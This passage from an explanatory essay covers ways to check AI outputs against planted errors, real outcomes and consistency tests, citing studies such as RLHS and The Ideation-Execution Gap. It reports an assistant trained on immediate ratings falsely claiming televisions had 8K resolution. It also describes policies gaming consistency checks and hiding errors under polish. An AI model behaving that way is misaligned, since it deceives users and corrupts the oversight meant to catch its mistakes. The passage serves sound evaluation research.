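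Experimenters can partly fix this by planting the same mistakes in outputs from every policy. If experts find a planted wrong date in 60% of the starting policy's reports but only 35% of the optimized policy's, then length or polish has made the same mistake harder to find. Experimenters can also collect real errors that the policy made and the judges accepted, such as programs that later failed stronger tests, and show them to new judges.

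McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI looked on a large scale for mistakes that models had actually made. They ran their critic on many ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, mostly from tasks that did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique in front of them, and in 24% of these cases they found a problem that substantially lowered its rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater marked down "flawless" answers to a similar extent only 6% of the time. The figures are not directly comparable, since the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged.

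Experimenters can plant only the kinds of error they know about. They could not have thought of planting the mistake about DNA replication, for example, before someone noticed it. A low miss rate for planted errors therefore shows only that a panel can catch the kinds of error the experimenters thought of, though a high miss rate is still good evidence against the panel.

### Waiting for the outcome

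Some errors become visible when people act on an output. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 participants each carried out one research idea that experts had already scored on paper. Each idea came from either an expert or an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants spent about 100 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the results from 1 to 10.

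| | Before execution | After execution |
|---|---|---|
| Expected or actual effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Expected or actual effectiveness, human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall score, AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Overall score, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |

An expert panel scoring only the written ideas would have reported a clear advantage for the AI, but that advantage disappeared after execution. The scores of AI ideas fell significantly more than those of human ideas on all four qualities measured at both stages. Human ideas scored higher after execution, but the difference was not significant when the researchers averaged the reviews for each idea. This is strong evidence that the experts had overrated the AI's ideas relative to the human ones, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

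Before execution, reviewers often assumed that a proposed method would work. Afterwards they could see the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Some AI ideas had impressed reviewers because they included studies with experts or native speakers, but the participants replaced these studies with automatic evaluation to save time and money. This happened to only six ideas, and removing them did not change the conclusions.

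The final scores were still expert judgments, so executing the ideas exposed errors that experiments could reveal but not errors shared by the whole field. The study covered only ideas for new ways of prompting language models, and it compared two sources of ideas rather than tracking one policy as optimization increased.

Feedback given with hindsight applies the same principle to training. *RLHS* simulated a marketplace in which the assistant could see each product's features but the shopper, played by an AI model, could not. True utility was −1 if the shopper bought a product that lacked a required feature and 0 if they bought nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Training on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction but pushed true utility below zero. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed that two televisions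 had the 8K resolution the shopper wanted. When shoppers instead rated the assistant after learning how the purchase had turned out, satisfaction and true utility rose together.

The researchers argue that an assistant gains nothing by exaggerating when it is rated on simulated outcomes, even if the simulation is inaccurate. Exaggeration can improve an immediate rating by influencing what the shopper expects, but a simulated outcome depends on the purchase and not on what the assistant said about it. A policy could still learn to recommend whatever the simulation wrongly predicts will turn out well. This risk is small when the simulation has a list of product features, but much larger for medical or career advice.

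### Why outcomes cannot replace the other measures

Real outcomes often arrive too late. It may take years to find out whether career advice was good, and by then developers will have replaced the policy. Getting outcomes sooner by carrying out the policies' ideas takes a lot of work. Carrying out 250 ideas from each of five policies, at about 100 hours per idea, would take around 125,000 hours, about 18 times as long as having a three-expert panel review the same number of outputs at GDPval's pace.

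Outcomes are also noisy, because luck and other people's decisions affect them. Suppose good advice leads to success 60% of the time and bad advice 50% of the time. Success is then a gold measure with s = 0.60 and f = 0.50, and it shrinks every gain to a tenth of its true size. Detecting a 10-point increase in the share of good advice would take about 39,000 outcomes from each policy, compared with about 400 verdicts from a perfect judge. If the luck doesn't depend on how the policy words its advice, this noise flattens the curve without moving its peak.

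People also have to follow advice before it can have an outcome. If they follow only the advice that persuades them, the researcher learns nothing about the rest, and the sample changes as the policy becomes more persuasive. Many outputs have no later outcome, so outcomes are most useful for checking a small sample of expert verdicts on tasks with quick results, such as short experiments or software that people run.

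### Contradictions

Consistency checks can expose some errors without an answer key, an expert or a later outcome. The experimenter asks for the same information in two ways, for example by rewording a question or asking for the probability of an event and of its opposite. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong. Suppose a policy answers 1,000 questions, each asked in two equivalent wordings, and its two answers conflict on 120 of them. At least 120 of its 2,000 answers, or 6%, are wrong, though the number may be much higher.

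The same reasoning applies to judges. Some radiologists in Brady's review had major disagreements with their own earlier reports in 32% of cases, so at least 16% of their readings, counting both the first and second, must have been wrong. Experimenters can test a panel the same way by showing it some outputs twice or by reversing the order of two outputs in a comparison.

Checks for contradictions miss mistakes that a policy makes consistently. If training penalizes contradictions, a policy can avoid the penalty by giving the same wrong answer to both wordings of a question. The number of contradictions would then fall while the number of wrong answers stayed the same or rose.
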